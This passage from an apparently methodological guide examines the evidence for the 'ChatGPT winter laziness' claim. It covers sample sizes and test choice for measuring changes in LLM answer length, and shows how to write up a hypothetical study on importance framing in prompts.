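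Van der Watt (2023), in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, reports that Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, also considered Lynch's *t*-test invalid because answer lengths aren't normally distributed. Arawjo ran a different test and found no significant difference. He may be the unnamed user with 80 answers per month, but neither account confirms this, and van der Watt doesn't give Arawjo's sample size.

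Answer lengths are often skewed, as the objection says, but this does little to weaken Lynch's result. A *t*-test compares averages, and averages of 477 answers are close to normally distributed unless a few answers are extremely long. Skew is a better reason to use logarithms or a permutation test than to dismiss a *p*-value this small. If Arawjo's finding came from the smaller sample, low power could explain it whichever test he used.

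Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CFO Dive that the difference was small enough to be due to chance. But chance variation between answers is unlikely to explain a gap of five standard errors if both sets of answers were collected under the same conditions. The bigger problem is that Lynch tested only one coding request, and collecting more answers to it wouldn't help. His gap is 0.051 in logarithms, about a third of the *τ* of 0.15 assumed above. If the month had no effect on average but its effect varied between tasks with that *τ*, about three quarters of tasks would show a true gap at least this large in either direction.

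Two months are also too few to support a claim about winter. Zahran and colleagues found that January dates changed the output of one Llama model five times as much as its median date did. For Mistral and gpt-oss, the year mattered more. So any two months might differ for reasons unrelated to holidays. A better test would use all twelve months and several hundred requests. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the hypothesis "not proven" at the time, and neither the original test nor the replication has settled whether it is true.

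Lynch's figures are still useful for planning. The standard deviation of 633 is about 15% of the average length, so *σ* for that request was roughly 0.15, well below the 0.4 assumed in the importance study. If this were typical, a comparison with five answers per arm would need only about 140 tasks. But answers to open questions may vary more than code for a specified task, which is another reason to run a pilot.

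### Writing up the result

Suppose that the importance study used 382 tasks and five answers per arm, with these results:

| Importance compared with | Change in answer length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | +8.7% | +5.5% to +11.9% |
| Keyboard placebo | +5.0% | +2.0% to +8.2% |
| Radio placebo | +4.2% | +1.2% to +7.3% |
| Reworded request | +6.0% | +2.9% to +9.1% |

The main result is that calling a task important lengthened answers by about 5% compared with an equally long, trivial remark about a keyboard. The other two matched controls gave similar figures, so the finding doesn't depend much on the choice of control. Adding the importance sentence to a plain request lengthened answers by about 9%, compared with about 3.5% for the keyboard remark.

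If the change had been +5% against the keyboard placebo and −1% against the radio placebo, the researcher couldn't attribute the increase to importance. The write-up should then report both figures, even though the keyboard placebo was the main control. Choosing the more favourable figure afterwards would defeat the purpose of naming a main control in advance.

Even when the controls agree, the result doesn't explain why the model writes more. The effect could still come from preference tuning that rewarded longer answers in general.

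To let other researchers repeat the study, the write-up should include every prompt with its token count, the model version, the date in the system prompt, the sampling settings and the output cap. It should also give the number of refusals, empty replies and truncated answers in each arm, along with the estimates of *σ* and *τ*, which the next researcher can use to calculate a sample size.
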